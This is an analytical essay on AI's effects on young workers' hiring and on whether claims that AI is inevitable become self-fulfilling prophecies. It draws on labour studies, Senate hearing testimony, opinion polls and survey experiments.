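So far AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States, but it may be making careers harder for young people to start. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, analysed payroll records of millions of American workers. By June 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was about 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the previous version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping a person do it.

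Huxiu's *Young people's predicament is more than trouble finding work* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the research, attributes the 19% gap mainly to reduced hiring rather than dismissals. It also relays several of the researchers' cautions: the gap shrinks after they allow for education, part of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in their payroll data than in some national surveys.

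Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in government survey data. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. Both studies may be right, because young people who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may take one elsewhere, as young women did when switchboard jobs disappeared. They would then be employed, though perhaps in work that pays or teaches them less.

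If the main effect is on hiring, the usual help for displaced workers will miss many of the people affected. Someone who was never hired gets no severance and may not qualify for retraining meant for laid-off workers. Huxiu also points out that AI is taking over the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets through which beginners used to learn judgement. Subsidised apprenticeships might help more than income support, because employers who save money by not training beginners leave other firms short of experienced workers later.

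New work may not appear as quickly as it did for the telephone operators. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, expects workers to do better if firms use AI to create new tasks for them, but adds that they will still need bargaining power. The economist David Ricardo, who had once thought that machinery always helped workers, wrote in 1821 that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labour. An AI that could do every new task as cheaply as the old ones would come close to Ricardo's case. Retraining would then do little good, and most people would need a share of the income from the machines.

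Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the change to be slower than that. They consider AI transformative, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than technical progress will. A hospital, for example, may have a capable model long before it works out who is responsible for the model's mistakes. While Ogburn saw slow institutions mainly as a problem, Kapoor and colleagues also value institutions as a source of stability, though they think many need serious reform.

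If they are right, societies have some time to adapt and some control over the pace. But competition may push firms to hand over decisions before making the necessary changes, and AI able to run a whole company could bypass slow-moving organisations.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. This could mean keeping staff who can run a power grid when its software fails, or repairing weaknesses in computer systems before attackers find them. Such measures are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, and opponents of AI can also support them.

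Hollywood's screenwriters adapted to AI in 2023 by striking for 148 days. Their agreement lets writers use AI if the studio consents, but a studio can't require them to use it, and must tell them if any material it gives them came from AI. The writers resisted the terms on which the studios wanted to use AI, and got better ones, without trying to stop anyone from building the models.

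## Does calling a technology inevitable help to make it so?

A false belief can come true because people act on it. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is about to fail, and depositors ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. In another example, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, arm against each other, and end up fighting. Whoever made the prediction can then cite the outcome as proof that they were right all along.

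Something similar could happen with a technology. An investor who thinks rivals will fund it anyway may see no point in holding back. A researcher may take a job developing it for the same reason, and a lawmaker may decide that a ban would only hurt domestic firms. If enough people reason this way, the technology arrives and seems to have been inevitable.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for calling something a self-fulfilling prophecy. The belief must cause the outcome, so that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. At least some of the people involved must also misunderstand this and think their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but Biggs doesn't count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because they know that is the reason.

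A forecast can change how many firms build a technology without changing whether it gets built. Suppose ten firms could build it. Two will build it whatever the others do, two will never build it, and six will build it only if they expect at least five others to. If the six expect little competition, only two firms build it. If a forecast convinces the six that most of the industry will go ahead, eight firms build it, and the forecast looks correct. The forecast would determine whether anyone built the technology only if the first two firms also based their decisions on what they expected the others to do. Two governments in an assurance game are in that position, since each will build only if it thinks the other probably will.

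Critics who say that proponents are bringing a technology about by calling it inevitable are also saying that it wasn't inevitable when the proponents made that claim. If the technology were coming whatever anyone believed, calling it inevitable could at most change when it arrived.

### Two cases from computing

Sam Altman gave inevitability as a reason to build AI before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message). They and others founded OpenAI that December. When its chatbot ChatGPT became hugely popular seven years later, Google rushed to release a rival.

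Altman's belief therefore helped add another AI developer and probably sped up the one he was worried about. It is much less clear that his belief passes Biggs's test, because if he had thought AI could be stopped and had stayed out, Google would still have had its own large research groups. Somebody would probably have built similar systems later.

Moore's law is an older example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and predicted that this would continue. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* describes how the industry wrote the prediction into a shared roadmap, which gave every firm a target even when the firm didn't know what the others were doing. Moore agreed that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Bits&Chips.

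The people who ran chip companies largely understood this, so Moore's law meets Biggs's second condition only in part. The belief's effect was also limited. Intel still believed in the law in the 2010s, but one of its new manufacturing processes came years late because the engineering was too hard. Wally Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, attributes the steady pace to the fall in costs as an industry's total output grows, which would have happened to some extent without a famous prediction. A shared forecast can coordinate firms and speed them up, but only towards something that is physically possible and that customers will pay for.

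### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) repeats a standard example in which an economist predicts a wheat glut and falling prices. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes.

This doesn't make public forecasting hopeless. Harel discusses a theorem from 1954 by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who showed that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often find a forecast that stays correct after they hear it. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 90% chance of arriving if nobody hears a forecast, and that the chance falls by half a point for every percentage point in the announced figure. A forecaster who announces 90% will be wrong, because the chance will fall to 45%. The right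 figure to announce is the F that solves:

F = 90 − F/2

The answer is 60%. Someone who calls the technology inevitable claims that the chance stays close to 100% however people react. That claim is about politics and economics as well as engineering, and it needs its own evidence.

A frightening forecast is more likely to defeat itself if its audience thinks the outcome can be prevented. When President Kennedy warned that nuclear weapons would spread, he was also seeking support for a test ban. A warning that disaster will come unless governments act gives them a reason to try to prevent it, whereas a warning that it will come whatever they do gives them a reason only to prepare.

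### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how this kind of talk enters lawmaking, using six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Three beliefs came up often: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values.

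William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software around the world. Altman said that OpenAI could either release its technology gradually, giving people time to come to terms with it, or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach points out that Altman left out the option of not building it.

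Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. Leach sees this as an example of a legislator dismissing a pause because he believed AI development was inevitable, even though he knew experts had asked for one.

This is good evidence that a senator set aside the idea of a pause because he thought nobody would stop. But Leach goes too far in writing that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider rules to slow AI development or limit the companies' power. At the first hearing, Altman recommended a government agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable models. Blumenthal may well have wanted regulation when he complained that the gold rush had no sheriffs, and about six weeks later he and the Republican senator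 Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system too.

The hearings also don't show that senators learned the idea from industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back, four months before Dally used the same image at the third. Senators also heard from people outside industry. Two witnesses at the second hearing, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Leach gives representative examples of each theme but not a count, so the study can't show whether talk of inevitability was more common than talk of control.

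Leach also says the industry contradicts itself by claiming that AI is unstoppable and yet so fragile that strict rules would make it stagnate. Both claims can be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but fragile in America, because strict American rules might drive the work abroad without ending it. But then the witnesses are really arguing about which country leads, and a senator who hears that AI is inevitable should ask whether that means in America or worldwide.

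Lawmakers elsewhere face similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient rules may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If governments relax their rules because they expect each other to do so, their expectations will come true.

### Builders and critics tell similar stories

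Company leaders also make the claim in essays for the public. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two such essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman describes history as a series of ages, with a path leading to the next one, and sums up decades of disputed research in the words "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that this makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like something that happened to humanity. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about Altman's essay, and adds that the sense of inevitability helps justify enormous investment.

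Barkett's reading of Altman is fairly convincing, although Altman also says that the path needs "human will". Barkett's reading of Amodei is weaker. In the passage where Barkett finds the clearest claim about destiny, Amodei says that basic moral intuitions tend to lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This is a hedged claim about politics, in which AI could speed the process up.

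Opponents of AI can sound just as certain about where it is heading. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms such as discrimination. They find determinism in all three. Andreessen expects abundance from free markets, while MIRI expects catastrophe and DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless people do what their texts recommend.

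That last condition matters more than Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. MIRI predicts disaster to persuade governments to stop it, so it hopes its prophecy will be self-defeating. DAIR says that people can refuse to build harmful systems. So neither holds the inevitability thesis. Senator Bernie Sanders is a better example of a critic who talks like a determinist. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* describes a video from October 2025 in which he presents AI as something that a few technologists have unleashed and nobody controls.

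All these studies interpret texts, so they can't show how the texts affected anyone. Barkett says so, and Oldenburg and Papyshev write that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

### Expecting it and opposing it

Many people seem to expect advanced AI and still want to pause it, which is some evidence against the idea that talk of inevitability makes people give up. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 75% expected somebody to develop "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and 67% expected "superhuman" AI. Yet 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its developers prove it safe. Since 75% and 64% add up to 139%, at least 39% of the sample must have both expected expert-level AI and wanted a pause.

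The poll also sorted people by how well they judged what AI can already do:

| Score on the quiz | Expect expert-level AI | Would develop it only once it is proved safe, or never |
|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 71% |
| Moderate | 74% | 58% |
| Low | 59% | 45% |

So the groups most likely to expect the technology were also the most opposed to building it under current conditions. This is partly because the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people, so people who worried about AI would have scored higher.

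The poll was done for the Future of Life Institute, which was about to call for a ban on superintelligence. The wording was fairly balanced, since respondents read that supporters expect many benefits and critics warn of serious risks. But they also read that Google, OpenAI and other companies were already working on expert-level AI, which may have made them more likely to expect it. Respondents rated each policy separately, so some of the 64% might have preferred a milder one.

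Other polls suggest that the support is real but depends on the question. In an earlier survey with more neutral wording, Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause on AI research and 25% against, while YouGov polls had found 58–61% in favour. When the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired each option with its strongest objection, likely voters preferred compulsory safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

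These polls show that people can believe a technology is coming and still oppose it, but they don't show whether the belief makes people less likely to act on that opposition. Telling a pollster that you want a pause is easy, whereas campaigning for one takes time and money, and people who expect to lose may not do it.

### How to measure the effect

An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang comes closer to testing cause and effect. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, as UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) explains. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many occupations by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Only the 2060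 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

Menon and Zhang designed their experiment to test the effect of a forecast's date, not of calling a technology inevitable. They also compared everyone who read a forecast with those who read none, which is closer to the question here. Reading any forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but did not detectably change their views on policy. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error for a yes-or-no question would be about five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The result is evidence against the idea that one alarming forecast will rouse the public to prevent what it predicts, and against the idea that one forecast will make people give up.

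A direct test would give all participants the same facts about a technology and change only one sentence. Half would read that somebody will build it whatever governments do, and half that governments could still prevent it. Researchers would then invite everyone to write to a representative or give part of their payment to a campaign, and count how many did.

Researchers could use the same method to study lawmakers. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, randomly assigned American state legislators to receive different emails about AI. Emails that told a story, such as one about competition with China, raised engagement by 34% compared with a basic message, and expert information raised it by 28%. They measured engagement by clicks and webinar attendance, which show interest but not agreement. If researchers split the same 7,300 or so legislators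 between two versions of a message, they could reliably detect a fall from 12% to 10% in the share willing to support a bill. The experiment would probably still underestimate the effect, because one email is weak compared with years of hearing the same thing from everyone.

None of this would show whether talk of inevitability changes what gets built. Biggs suggests testing that by looking for cases where a belief later proved false. Fear of a German atomic bomb that was nowhere near completion helped produce an American one. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet total at only 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook the United States. Americans' mistaken fear probably helped create the large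 Soviet force they had imagined, though other things also drove the build-up, including Soviet humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

Researchers could confidentially ask investors and company leaders each year how likely their rivals are to build a particular AI system. They could then test whether those who gave higher estimates later spent more, after adjusting for how well the technology worked when they answered. If they did not, the self-fulfilling account would look weak.

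### Does it matter who says it?

Many of the people who call AI inevitable sell it, and the claim helps them raise money and discourage regulation. Barkett mentions the view that such rhetoric keeps company valuations high. The usual reply is that a forecast isn't false just because the forecaster profits from it.

Both points are correct, because a speaker's motive affects how strong a statement is as evidence, but not whether it is true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a technology is inevitable. If a company's chief executive would call it inevitable 95% of the time if it was and 90% of the time if it wasn't, hearing the claim should raise the listener's estimate only to about 51%. If an independent forecaster would call it inevitable 80% of the time if it was and 20% of the time if it wasn't, the estimate should rise to 80%.

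By the same reasoning, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. In 2026, Altman and Amodei called for the industry to slow down or accept limits. Doing so could cost their companies money, though limits can also protect leading firms from newer rivals. Their proposals make sense only if companies and governments can influence the pace of development.

The claim that a technology is inevitable is not always just a sales pitch. Altman's email to Musk was private, and he had no AI company to protect when he wrote it, although he was seeking support for a new project. Critics have interests too. The Future of Life Institute cited another poll when it launched a new campaign to prohibit superintelligence in March 2026 (Hardin, 2026). Having a stake is not enough to refute someone, because then we would have to dismiss these polls as well.

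A speaker's interest matters most when listeners can't check the reasons. Anyone can look up whether Britain's ban on exporting machinery failed, so it makes little difference that Barnett and colleagues sell products to AI labs. But when an executive says a rival is months from a breakthrough, or that an unreleased model shows progress can't be stopped, a senator has to take much of the claim on trust and should ask for evidence before giving up on a law.
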